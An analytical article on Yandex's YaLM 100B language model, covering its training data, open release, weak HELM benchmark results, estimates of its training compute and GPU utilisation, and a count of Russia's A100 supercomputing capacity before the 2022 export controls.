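# Yandex's YaLM 100B and Russian AI Training Compute Before the Export Controls

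## What is YaLM 100B, and how good was it?

YaLM 100B is a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a passage continues. It works in Russian and English. Yandex published it on 23 June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and let anyone, including businesses, download and use it. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company, with a search engine, email, a news aggregator and apps for navigation, translation and ride-hailing, according to Silicon Republic's *Russia's Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022). Yandex stated that it trained the model on 800 NVIDIA A100 chips for 65 days, which helps in estimating how much AI computing power Russia had when Western governments restricted chip exports to it in 2022.

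YaLM has 100 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model processes a very long sequence of tokens in batches, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the model's predictions. Nearly all of this is arithmetic on decimal numbers, and one such operation is called a FLOP. Engineers measure training compute, the total number of operations that training takes, in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

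The chips that do the arithmetic are mostly graphics chips, or GPUs. The A100, sold with either 40 or 80 GB of memory, was NVIDIA's main data-centre chip for AI from 2020. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

### Design and training text

The Hugging Face model card, *YaLM 100B*, describes a "GPT-like" network, meaning one with the same general design as OpenAI's GPT-3. The model reads the text so far, predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Yandex trained it on 1.7 TB of Russian and English text.

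The README that accompanies the code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *yalm-100b*, gives a fuller account. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens. About a quarter came from The Pile, an open English dataset by the research group EleutherAI, and about three quarters was Russian text that Yandex had gathered. Russian web pages from the Yandex search index made up 49% of the total, news from the same index 12%, books 10%, a Russian research collection called Taiga 3%, social media dialogues 1.5% and the Russian Wikipedia 0.5%. The percentages are approximate and add up to slightly more than 100. Training went through some parts of the data as many as three times.

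The web pages took the most work. Yandex began with about 100 TB and kept about 1 TB. It kept one copy from each cluster of near-identical texts, then discarded texts of extreme length, texts with too few natural sentences, and texts with unusually high or low entropy (a measure of unpredictability that helps detect both gibberish and repetition). It also dropped whole sites with repetitive wording, such as online shops. The last filter was a small model trained to distinguish random pages from pages linked in Russian tweets with at least one reply, which served as examples of good writing. Yandex discarded the pages that scored low.

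So roughly three fifths of YaLM's training data came from the index Yandex had built for its search engine. Only a quarter of the 300 billion training tokens, or 75 billion, were English, whereas EleutherAI trained GPT-J, a model with only 6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens from The Pile. The small amount of English matters for the test results below, nearly all of which are in English.

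### The smaller models that came before

YaLM 100B was the largest of a family of models that Yandex already used in its products. At its 2021 conference, the company showed its voice assistant, Alice, using a YaLM model to make up stories on request. According to Yandex's *yet another conference 2021 turning a new page* (2021), the model was trained "on Yandex supercomputers". In an undated announcement of a search update, Yandex described models of up to 13 billion parameters that produced up to 17% of Alice's interactive replies, wrote captions for some search results and ranked the quick answers on the results page.

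When Yandex later launched a Russian-English version of its text generator Balaboba, it was already using YaLM models in more than 20 services, Russian Search News reported. The YaLM family ranged from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Balaboba, a toy that continues whatever a visitor types, used a 3-billion-parameter version, a sensible choice for a free public service because larger models cost more to run. The usefulness of YaLM in Alice or Search is poor evidence about the 100-billion-parameter model, since every use with a stated model size involved a much smaller one.

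### What Yandex released

Yandex released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits research and commercial use. The release contained the weights, the vocabulary (the list of tokens the model uses) and code to run the model, with example scripts and a ready-made software image. Yandex also posted charts of the training run, including changes to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

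The package did not include the original training code. According to the README, the published code is a stock example from DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for running very large models, with the few changes needed to make YaLM generate text. An outside group could use the model or study its parameters, but could not rerun Yandex's training from these files. Yandex did little with the repository afterwards. Ecosyste.ms lists ten commits (saved sets of changes) over the repository's life, and Yandex merged none of the nine changes that were proposed.

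The model needs about 200 GB of GPU memory to run because each of its 100 billion parameters takes up two bytes. A single A100 can't hold that much, so the code splits the model across several GPUs. Yandex tested it on four A100s with 80 GB each and on eight V100s, the A100's predecessor, with 32 GB each. A university laboratory or a company with a good server could run it, but not a hobbyist with one graphics card.

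### Was it the largest?

Yandex made stronger and weaker claims about YaLM's size. A news report carried by both Euronews (2022) and The Hindu's *Russia's Yandex opens public access to AI large language model* gives the most careful version, that YaLM had more parameters than any other open-source GPT-type model that businesses were free to use. In its own list of press releases, Yandex shortened this to "the largest GPT-like neural network in open source", without mentioning the licence.

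The careful version of the claim holds up against the models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had just released. One day before Yandex's announcement, Meta had published OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, and called it the largest unrestricted open-source model to date. YaLM was about 50% larger. OPT-175B, which Meta had made available a month earlier, is much larger than YaLM, but Meta had offered it to the AI research community on narrower terms than Apache 2.0. The careful version therefore holds up only because it mentions the licence. The press-release headline leaves the licence out, which makes its claim doubtful at best.

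YaLM 100B led in size for only a few weeks, until BigScience, an international research collaboration, published the weights of BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. It kept the record among Russian models for longer. In *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian*, Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues (2023) still called it the largest publicly available Russian model. The largest of the 13 models they released has 1.74 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of YaLM's count.

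### Why publish it, and why then

Yandex said it released YaLM 100B to widen access to the technology. In a blog post that Silicon Republic quoted, the company wrote that training such a model takes millions of dollars, experts and years of development, so only major companies have the technology, and that the field's growth could wane without new research. Analytics India Magazine's *Everyone is Open Sourcing their Language Models* quoted Petr Popov, chief executive of Yandex Technologies, as saying it mattered to the company that "not only the largest IT companies have access to modern technologies". Meta had said much the same about OPT-175B the month before.

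Yandex was in trouble at the time. It had fallen to a loss in the first quarter of 2022 and had warned investors of possible harm from sanctions. Its deputy chief executive had left, and its chief executive stepped down in June after the European Union put him on its sanctions list. On the day it released YaLM, Yandex also announced that it had bought back 93% of its convertible notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares. Its stated reasons for the release were ordinary ones for an AI company in 2022. Yandex may also have wanted to win goodwill abroad or keep its engineers proud of their employer, but nothing in its statements supports either motive.

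### The Stanford evaluation

Yandex published the model without the usual table of test scores. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University, provided the first public results that outsiders could compare. It tested 30 models from 12 organisations. The Stanford team knew of no earlier public results for YaLM, and such gaps were common. On average, developers and others had tried each model on only 18% of HELM's core tests, often under conditions that made scores impossible to compare.

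HELM gave every model the same questions in the same format. The method is few-shot prompting. The researchers put up to five worked examples at the top of the prompt, followed by the real question, and the model continues the text with its answer. Nobody adjusts the parameters for the task. There were 16 core tests, covering question answering, search, summarisation and the classification of texts, and the team repeated its runs with three different sets of worked examples. Testing YaLM took eight A100s and about 2,200 GPU-hours. (The original suite now goes by the name HELM Classic, since Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) introduced a lighter successor.)

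YaLM did badly. HELM's summary measure is the win rate, which is the chance that a model outscores a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen core test. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the best model in the study, won more than 90% of its comparisons on accuracy. YaLM won fewer than 25%, which Liang and colleagues called "surprisingly poor". Ten models stood out at the top of the accuracy ranking, including all three open models larger than YaLM. YaLM was the only large model not among them.

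The table compares YaLM with those three, using figures from Liang and colleagues. In the IMDB test, a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Parameters | Training languages | Overall accuracy | IMDB | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM 100B (Yandex) | 100 billion | about 75% Russian, 25% English | win rate below 25% | 83.6% | 55% or less |
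| OPT-175B (Meta) | 175 billion | mostly English | top ten | about 95% | 50.2% |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | 46 languages, plus program code | top ten, near the bottom | about 95% | about 61% |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University) | 130 billion | English and Chinese | top ten | 95.5% | 55% or less |

The IMDB result is the most informative single score because the task is easy. Much smaller models reached about 95% on it, including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. YaLM's error rate was more than three times theirs. Its confidence was also a poor guide to whether it was right. Its calibration error on HELM, the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and the share that are correct, was 0.418, compared with 0.353 for BLOOM and 0.18 for GLM-130B. The models' scores differ much less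 on CivilComments, where even OPT-175B did no better than guessing.

YaLM's results on harmful output were mixed. When given toxic openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, it wrote something toxic 15.7% of the time. Several other models also exceeded 10%. YaLM's rate fell to 2.8% with harmless openings. Its summaries of news articles showed the greatest racial imbalance in the groups they mentioned, but it was less skewed than most models on a test with questions about stories.

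### How much of this is the language?

HELM's core tests were all in English, but only a quarter of YaLM's training text was. Liang and colleagues offered this as a possible reason for the low win rate. It must be part of the reason, since a model trained on 75 billion tokens of English has had less chance to learn idioms and facts from English text than a model of similar size trained on little else.

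I don't mean that the language mix settles the matter, though, and the other rows of the table are the reason.

BigScience trained BLOOM on 46 languages, and it still reached the top ten. GLM-130B's training data was split between English and Chinese, and it had the best IMDB score of all. Evidently, a model trained on more than one language can still get good results in English. YaLM may have had too little English in its training data, or something else in its training may have gone less well, but HELM's tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

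The scores are also somewhat noisy. For most models, accuracy barely changed when the researchers swapped one set of worked examples for another, but YaLM was one of four exceptions among the 28 models compared. Prompt format can matter a great deal too. One change of wording cut BLOOM's score on a question-answering test from around 60% to 8.5%, so a format that suited YaLM better might have raised its scores. The researchers also could not run YaLM on tests that require a model to report probabilities for a given text, such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely ending to a passage. But GLM-130B missed those tests as well and ranked far higher, and noise is a weak explanation for YaLM losing three comparisons in four.

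A fair test of YaLM 100B would be in Russian, its main language. The obvious candidate is Russian SuperGLUE, a set of nine tasks on reading, inference and common sense. Zmitrovich and colleagues list a score of 71.1 out of 100 for "YaLM P-tune", against 75.2 for their own best model and 81.1 for humans. P-tuning leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that act as a prompt, so the score reflects training on the tasks and is not comparable with HELM's few-shot results. More importantly, the table doesn't list the size of this YaLM, and the family started at 1 billion parameters. The result shows that some Yandex model handled Russian well, but it can't be treated as a score for YaLM 100B, whose ability in Russian has no clear public measurement.

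## How much computing did the training take?

YaLM's training took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP (10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros). Yandex's README gives no total, so this is an estimate from the size of the model and the amount of text. Another common method, which starts from the number of chips and days, can give more than twice as much because the training used only about 13% of the chips' computing capacity.

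### Counting from the chips

Multiplying Yandex's 800 A100s by 65 days of 24 hours gives 1,248,000 GPU-hours, or about 4.5 billion GPU-seconds. An A100's peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, the format developers generally used for large models at the time. If all 800 chips had run at that speed for the full 65 days, they would have done 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training runs fall far short of peak speed because chips are idle while data arrives from their own memory or from other chips, and when something breaks. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the operations the model's training requires. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that tracks AI computing, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. When a developer has not published a figure, Epoch often assumes 30%, which for YaLM would mean 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

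### Counting from the model

The other method needs no guess about how busy the chips were. For each token it reads, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

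training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For YaLM, 6 × 100 billion × 300 billion is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that by the theoretical maximum of 1.4 × 10^24 gives a utilisation of about 13%. On average, each A100 did about 40 trillion useful operations per second out of a possible 312 trillion.

The README on Ecosyste.ms gives 300 billion as the number of tokens the model "consumed" in training, not the size of the collection, so the count already includes the repeated passes through some of the data.

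### Which figure to prefer

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the parameters and tokens are known, because the hardware method depends on an assumed utilisation rate. For YaLM, the assumed rate of 30% would be right only if Yandex had trained on 700 billion tokens, more than twice what it reported.

Epoch estimates that YaLM's training took 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 16%. Epoch's table of large training runs, *Compute-intensive models*, gives no working for this figure, and the group's usual methods do not reproduce it. Counting operations gives 1.8 × 10^23, and the hardware method at 30% utilisation gives 4.2 × 10^23. The geometric mean of the two, which Epoch used for GLM-130B, would be 2.8 × 10^23. Epoch marks the entry "Likely", meaning it expects the value to be right to within a factor of ten, so its figure and 1.8 × 10^23 don't really conflict. The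 lower figure is preferable because anyone can check it.

### Other training runs on the same chip

The utilisation reported for Bloomberg's finance model, BloombergGPT, makes Yandex's run look less efficient by comparison than it was. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the company used 512 A100s for about 53 days and did 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP, about 32% of the chips' peak. That total includes repeated arithmetic, because Bloomberg's engineers saved memory by discarding many intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. This method, called activation checkpointing, added about a third to the work. By the six-operations rule, BloombergGPT took 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP and its utilisation was about 24%.

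The gap between Yandex and Bloomberg is smaller than it looks but still large. Bloomberg did nearly as much useful arithmetic in about half the GPU-hours.

GLM-130B, the English-Chinese model that beat YaLM on Stanford's tests, is the closest match to YaLM in number of chips and days of training. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report training it on 400 billion tokens during 60 days of access to 768 A100s. They report a utilisation of 32.5%, or 43.3% with recomputation included, but the rule gives only about 25% over the whole 60 days. Hardware failures interrupted the run many times, and the published figure presumably describes the periods when it was going well. The GLM team still did 1.7 times as much useful arithmetic as Yandex, with 11% fewer GPU-hours.

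Meta's OPT-175B did worse. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports speeds of up to 147 trillion FLOP per second on each of 992 A100s, or 47% of the chip's peak. Glenn Lockwood's online notes, *OPT-175B*, put the total at 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which probably includes recomputation. At the top reported speed, that would have taken 34 days. The notes give a training time of 56 days, but the run took 63 calendar days.

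HyperCLOVA, a Korean model by the internet company Naver, is a rougher comparison. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) gives 13.4 days for training the 82-billion-parameter version on 150 billion tokens, using a machine with 1,024 A100s. Utilisation was about 20% if Naver used every chip, and higher if it used fewer.

The table uses the same method for all five runs. Training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and utilisation covers the whole stated period, including interruptions.

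| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A100s | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM 100B | 100 billion | 300 billion | 800 | 65 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 13% |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 992 | 56–63 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 19–21% |
| HyperCLOVA 82B | 82 billion | 150 billion | 1,024 | 13.4 | 0.7 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| BloombergGPT | 51 billion | 569 billion | 512 | 53 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 24% |
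| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 768 | 60 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 25% |

All five are below 30% on this measure. YaLM is still clearly the lowest, at about half the level of BloombergGPT and GLM-130B.

Training YaLM took a little under 60% as much compute as training GPT-3 and about a fourteenth as much as training Google's PaLM. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, which OpenAI had presented two years before YaLM's release, and 2.5 × 10^24 for PaLM. Yandex's 800 chips would not have reached PaLM's total even if they had run at peak speed for all 65 days.

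### When the run took place

Yandex finished the training months before it released the model in June 2022, according to the training logs on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Yandex's *yalm-100b Commit History* (2022) dates the logs' upload to 25 June. The user artnitolog, who uploaded them in *add tf-logs*, kept the original file names. Each name includes the time when the logging software created the file, given as a Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

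The earliest of the 44 files starts on 30 December 2021 and the latest on 2 March 2022, so the run continued for a while after that date. Counting 65 days from the first file gives an end date of about 5 March, which fits Yandex's account well.

Yandex therefore had the 800 chips installed and working by the end of December 2021, eight weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. The run was nearly over by then, and it seems to have continued for about nine more days. Yandex can't have acquired the chips in response to the export controls of 2022, or to get around them.

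### Why was utilisation so low?

Restarts are the best-documented cause. The logging software opens a new file each time the training program starts, so 44 files suggest about 43 restarts. About half the restarts came within a day of the previous start, and on 11 and 12 January the software opened five new files in 29 hours. The file names don't show whether a machine had failed or an engineer had stopped the run to change a setting.

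Frequent restarts were normal at this scale. All the chips work in step, so one GPU failure forces the whole job to restart, as *LLM360 K2* (2025) explains. Its 480-GPU run had hardware trouble almost every week. *BLOOM* (2022) reports an average of one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs. On OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts in two months and estimated more than 70 automatic ones. That is over twice YaLM's number, yet OPT's utilisation was still higher.

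Idle time doesn't explain much either, judging by the sizes of the log files. A log grows as training proceeds, so a small file covering a long period suggests a stoppage. Most of YaLM's logs grew steadily, though the pace slowed gradually over the run, as it would if Yandex was making the batches larger. The clearest exception is from 27 to 29 January, when two files covering two days hold about as much as eight hours of normal training would produce. Such gaps add up to roughly three lost days out of 62. This is a crude measure, but it would have to be badly wrong for idle days to explain a utilisation of 13%.

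The logs are less useful for estimating repeated work. After a restart, training resumes from the last saved copy of the model and repeats every step since then. For repeated work to explain the whole gap between GLM-130B's 25% and YaLM's 13%, Yandex would have had to throw away about half of everything it computed, or some 17 hours of work per restart. That is possible if the engineers went back a long way whenever training became unstable. Meta's team returned to earlier copies of OPT for this reason. But developers normally save copies often enough to keep such losses small, and there is no direct evidence that Yandex lost this much.

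The most likely main cause is therefore that the GPUs ran slowly. Training needs several times the 200 GB of memory used to run the finished model, because it stores additional numbers for each parameter. Yandex had to spread these numbers over many GPUs, which then had to exchange data constantly. It used DeepSpeed, which offers memory-saving methods for this purpose. If Yandex also recomputed intermediate results, as Bloomberg did, its chips were doing arithmetic at about 17% of their peak speed, or 13% counting only useful arithmetic.

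But memory-saving methods don't have to slow training this much. The run described in *BloombergGPT* used both recomputation and a training state split across 128 GPUs, and it reached 24%. The difference could be due to the network between Yandex's servers or to how well its engineers had tuned the software. Some of the 800 chips may also have been idle for part of the 65 days. Yandex (2024) later released a training tool, YaFSDP, that saves memory and improves communication between GPUs, with speed gains of up to 26%. Its engineers evidently came to see memory use and communication as problems worth solving, but the tool doesn't show what slowed YaLM two years earlier.

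The low utilisation cost Yandex a good deal of time. At 30%, the same chips would have finished the same training in 28 days.

### What it would have cost to rent

At cloud prices, YaLM's 1,248,000 GPU-hours would have cost about $5.1 million. This assumes a rate of about $4.10 per A100-hour, based on *FinGPT* (2023), which puts the cost of BloombergGPT's 0.65 million GPU-hours at $2.67 million.

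The estimate assumes that the customer gets no discount and that this price, published in 2023 for a model that Bloomberg trained on Amazon's cloud, also applied in early 2022. At half the price, the bill would be $2.6 million. The estimate covers only the final run, not staff, data or failed attempts. Zeng and colleagues, for example, had more than 30 failed attempts before the final training of GLM-130B.

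Yandex's actual spending may have been quite different. It had trained earlier YaLM models on its own supercomputers, and a company that owns its machines pays for hardware, electricity and upkeep instead of an hourly rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns that what technology companies pay internally differs greatly from what customers pay for the same computing. Still, $5 million is consistent with Yandex's remark that such models take millions of dollars to train.

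### How small the run looks now

A training run above 10^23 FLOP was still fairly unusual in 2022. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models confirmed to exceed that threshold as of April 2024, and another 86 that might.

The largest entry in *Compute-intensive models* is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2,600 times YaLM's. Yandex's 800 chips would need about 460 years to do that much computing at their early 2022 pace. The largest training runs of 2026 have very probably widened the gap.

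Developers now train some very small models with as much computing as Yandex used for YaLM. The same table lists 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Granite 3.0 2B, which IBM released in October 2024. It has only 2.5 billion parameters, but IBM trained it on 12 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as Yandex used for YaLM.

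## How much AI training hardware did Russia have by early 2022?

Russia's publicly known supercomputers had about 4,700 A100s when Yandex began training YaLM at the end of December 2021. Yandex owned four fifths of them. Most of the rest belonged to Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and the telecom company MTS had 160. Sberbank and two universities also had about 1,400 older V100s. A V100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 125 trillion FLOP per second, or about 40% of an A100's, so the V100s add the equivalent of roughly 560 A100s.

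Much of this count comes from the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published every June and November. Owners enter voluntarily by running LINPACK, a standard test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations.

### How to count GPUs from a ranking

A TOP500 entry lists a machine's chip models and total number of "cores", but not its number of GPUs. For A100 machines, that is usually enough to work out the GPU count.

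Most A100 supercomputers consist of identical servers, or nodes, with eight GPUs and two ordinary processors each. In the Russian machines the processors are AMD models with 64 cores. The list counts an A100 as 108 cores, since the chip has 108 separate blocks of arithmetic units. One node therefore counts as:

2 × 64 + 8 × 108 = 992 cores

The TOP500 entry for MTS's Grom lists 19,840 cores. At 992 cores per node, that is exactly 20 nodes, or 160 GPUs. MTS AI's *We launched a supercomputer* mentions 320 GB of GPU memory, which is consistent with eight 40 GB GPUs per node.

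*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) used a similar method for machines around the world, dividing the number of GPU cores by the cores per chip and checking the results against machines with known chip counts.

For Russia, the method can be checked against Yandex's own figures. Galushkin's entry works out at 136 nodes, which matches the count in ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021), a page on a Moscow technology-market site. The results for the other two machines are slightly low, at 195 nodes instead of 199 for Chervonenkis and 132 instead of 137 for Lyapunov, presumably because Yandex left a few nodes out of the test runs.

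### The machines

The table shows all seven Russian entries in the November 2021 list. The GPU counts for Yandex come from the company, and the others were calculated from the core counts.

| Machine | Owner | GPUs | Maker | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100 (80 GB) | Yandex and NVIDIA | 19 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 A100 (80 GB) | Yandex and NVIDIA | 36 |
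| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 A100 (40 GB) | NVIDIA and Inspur (China) | 40 |
| Christofari Neo | Sberbank | 792 A100 (80 GB) | NVIDIA | 43 |
| Christofari | Sberbank | 1,200 V100 | NVIDIA | 72 |
| Lomonosov-2 | Moscow State University | older NVIDIA models | T-Platforms (Russia) | 241 |
| Grom | MTS | 160 A100 (40 GB) | NVIDIA | 294 |

Yandex's *Supercomputers* describes the company's three machines as dedicated to machine learning. Chervonenkis, the largest, uses NVIDIA's HGX design, which according to ICT.Moscow's *Chervonenkis* (2021) let Yandex train its largest models about twice as fast as a standard design. Lyapunov has about as many GPUs as Galushkin, but ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) lists the 40 GB version of the A100, which has half the memory of the 80 GB version. Any of the three machines was big enough for YaLM, whose 800 chips would have filled half of Chervonenkis or nearly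 three quarters of either of the others.

All three were running by November 2021, though Yandex may have switched them on well before that. They seem to have been new to the ranking, because MTS called Grom the third most powerful supercomputer in Russia when it launched the machine in July 2021. That would have been wrong if Yandex's machines had already been on the list.

Sberbank launched its first Christofari supercomputer in 2019. It presented the second, Christofari Neo, on 11 November 2021 and opened it to cloud customers on 1 December, according to ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank Presents its Second Supercomputer Christofari Neo* (2021). DatacenterDynamics, a trade news site, reported that Neo had "more than 700" A100s and was the most powerful machine in Russia, but corrected the ranking after the new TOP500 list placed Chervonenkis higher. Neo had 792 GPUs, about as many as Yandex used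 for YaLM alone.

The calculation is different for the older Christofari because NVIDIA built it from DGX-2 servers, each with 16 V100s and two 24-core processors. Each V100 counts as 80 cores, so each server counts as 1,328, and the listed total of 99,600 cores corresponds to 75 servers.

Universities had far less. HSE University in Moscow had 104 V100s in December 2020, according to *The cHARISMa Supercomputer of HSE University* (Kostenetsky, 2020). This was enough for seventh place among supercomputers in the CIS, a group of former Soviet states. The Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology had 96 V100s, four in each of 24 nodes, according to *Status of the AI Supercomputers Zhores and Zhores-2* (Rykovanov, Malyutin et al., 2025). The Lomonosov-2 supercomputer dates from 2014, and its K40 and P100 chips lack the units for fast matrix arithmetic that NVIDIA introduced with the V100.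 No Russian academic group could have trained a model like YaLM on its own university's listed machine in a reasonable time.

Nearly all of this growth was recent and commercial. *November 2022*, a Russian-language review of the TOP500 by Nikolai and Sergei Abramov (2023), calculates that Russia's share of the list's total performance peaked at 2.51% in 2009 and had fallen to 0.24% by June 2019. Purchases by Yandex, Sberbank and MTS then brought it back to roughly 1.5%. Russia ranked eighth in the world by total performance on the November 2021 list, up from 11th, according to ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). Lomonosov-2 was the only Russian machine on that list that did not belong to one of the three companies.

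### What Yandex could have trained

YaLM used 21% of Yandex's 3,776 listed A100s. Suppose the company had put all of them on a single model for the same 65 days, or 5.6 million seconds, at the 32% utilisation that Bloomberg reported:

3,776 × 5.6 million × 312 trillion × 0.32 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 85% of the compute Google used for PaLM, so in theory Yandex owned enough hardware for one of the largest training runs of early 2022.

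It could not have done this in practice. Bloomberg's 32% utilization includes repeated arithmetic, and without it the same fleet would have managed 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 13% Yandex achieved with YaLM, the fleet would have managed about 0.85 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of PaLM's total.

The larger problem is that Yandex's three machines were separate, each with its own fast InfiniBand network to carry data between its GPUs. A run across all three would have needed links of similar quality between them, or a training method that could tolerate slow ones. Lyapunov's smaller memory would also have made the work harder to divide. Yandex used the machines for other projects as well. Abramov and Abramov mention neural networks for search and Alice, and a company that depends on its search engine would not readily stop that work for two months.

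Yandex's largest single machine, Chervonenkis, is a better measure of what the company could do. Using all of it at 24% utilisation, Yandex would have needed about a month to do as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, or about eight weeks at YaLM's utilisation. Matching PaLM's total would have taken most of a year even at 24%.

Pooling all of Russia's listed A100s and V100s would raise the theoretical 65-day total to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the compute used to train PaLM. But Sberbank and Yandex were competitors, and Sberbank rented capacity on its machines to outside customers.

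### How this compared with other countries

Meta alone had more A100s than all the listed Russian machines combined. According to Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022), published a month before the invasion, its new cluster had 6,080 A100s and was planned to reach 16,000 that year. Meta also had an older cluster with 22,000 V100s.

The table compares some of the largest American clusters with Chervonenkis, with V100s expressed as A100 equivalents based on peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The GPU counts for Perlmutter, Selene and Voyager come from TOP500 core totals, adjusted for the number of processors and GPUs per node, and the count for Summit comes from Pilz and colleagues.

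| Cluster | Owner | GPUs | Equivalent in A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | US Department of Energy | 27,648 V100 | about 11,100 |
| Older research cluster | Meta | 22,000 V100 | about 8,800 |
| Perlmutter | US Department of Energy | 6,144 A100 | 6,144 |
| AI Research SuperCluster | Meta | 6,080 A100 | 6,080 |
| Selene | NVIDIA | 4,480 A100 | 4,480 |
| Voyager-EUS2 | Microsoft | 2,112 A100 | 2,112 |
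| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100 | 1,592 |

Chervonenkis was a respectable machine by world standards, three quarters the size of the largest cluster Microsoft had entered, but Russia had fewer such machines. Microsoft had four other clusters on the same list, each with 1,312 A100s, three in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

Comparing Russia with China is much harder. China had 173 systems on the list, more than any other country, but only two were in the top 100, where Russia had five. Russia plainly did not have more large computers than China. Abramov and Abramov cite 2021 reports of two Chinese machines, neither of them on the list, that could each exceed 10^18 FLOP per second, more than twice the score of Japan's Fugaku, then officially the fastest in the world.

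One of China's unlisted machines, Sunway OceanLight, had more than 100,000 Chinese-designed processors. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count them as AI chips, because they serve mainly as general-purpose processors, but included them because they can handle 16-bit numbers. In their data, China's share of the world's AI supercomputing rose to around 40% at the start of 2022, though they warn that this may reflect gaps in the data rather than a real rise. Even half that share would have been far larger than Russia's.

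### What the list leaves out

The count of 4,700 A100s is a minimum. The TOP500 is a poor guide to AI computing because it ranks machines by LINPACK, a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers, whereas developers train language models mostly with 16-bit numbers. For example, Lomonosov-2 ranks above Grom on the November 2021 list, although Grom is much better for training a language model.

A more serious problem is that companies have little reason to take part in TOP500. As Pilz and colleagues point out, the test takes up time that a company could spend training models, and a public entry reveals the company's hardware to competitors. Meta's older cluster, for example, had about four fifths as many V100s as Summit, the second-ranked machine in the world, yet it does not appear in the top 100. Entries can also be out of date. TOP500 (2026) still lists Chervonenkis with the same core count and score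 as in 2021, now in 101st place, so any GPUs that Yandex added later would not show up.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset, which adds company announcements and other public sources to the TOP500, covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. If the Russian count were equally incomplete, Russia would have had the equivalent of about 26,000 to 53,000 A100s. That seems too high, because Yandex and Sberbank were the most likely Russian buyers of large A100 clusters and both publicised theirs. But either company could have had many more GPUs in ordinary data-centre servers, and smaller firms could have bought them a few at a time.

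The capacity of Russia's military supercomputers is unknown. The nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, VNIIEF, designed its own network for connecting supercomputer nodes, which suggests that it builds supercomputers, but none appear on the list. A weapons laboratory would want computers mainly for physical simulation, and we don't know whether any of VNIIEF's machines had GPUs suitable for training large models.

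### Imported chips

All seven listed Russian machines ran on American-designed chips, with GPUs from NVIDIA and main processors from AMD or Intel. Yandex's machines also used network switches from Mellanox, an Israeli company that NVIDIA had bought in 2020. Lomonosov-2 was the only machine that a Russian company, T-Platforms, had built without a foreign partner, and it too used Intel and NVIDIA parts.

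Russian industry could supply some of the hardware around the chips. ICT.Moscow's *Yandex Releases the First Batch of its Own Servers* (2021) reported that in November 2021 Yandex produced its first batch of servers made in Russia, with a design similar to those in its supercomputers. The production line belonged to a joint venture whose partners included Gigabyte, a Taiwanese hardware maker. Russian institutes had also designed several supercomputer networks, though according to Abramov and Abramov only one of them, SKIF 3D-torus, had been used in a TOP500 machine. A Russian network was therefore possible, but unproven with GPUs at this scale.

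The GPUs were harder to replace. The accelerators in the TOP500 between 2011 and 2022, meaning GPUs and other chips that speed up heavy arithmetic, all came from American, Japanese and Chinese designers. Abramov and Abramov present the Japanese and Chinese projects as an example for Russia to follow, which suggests that Russia had no comparable chip of its own.

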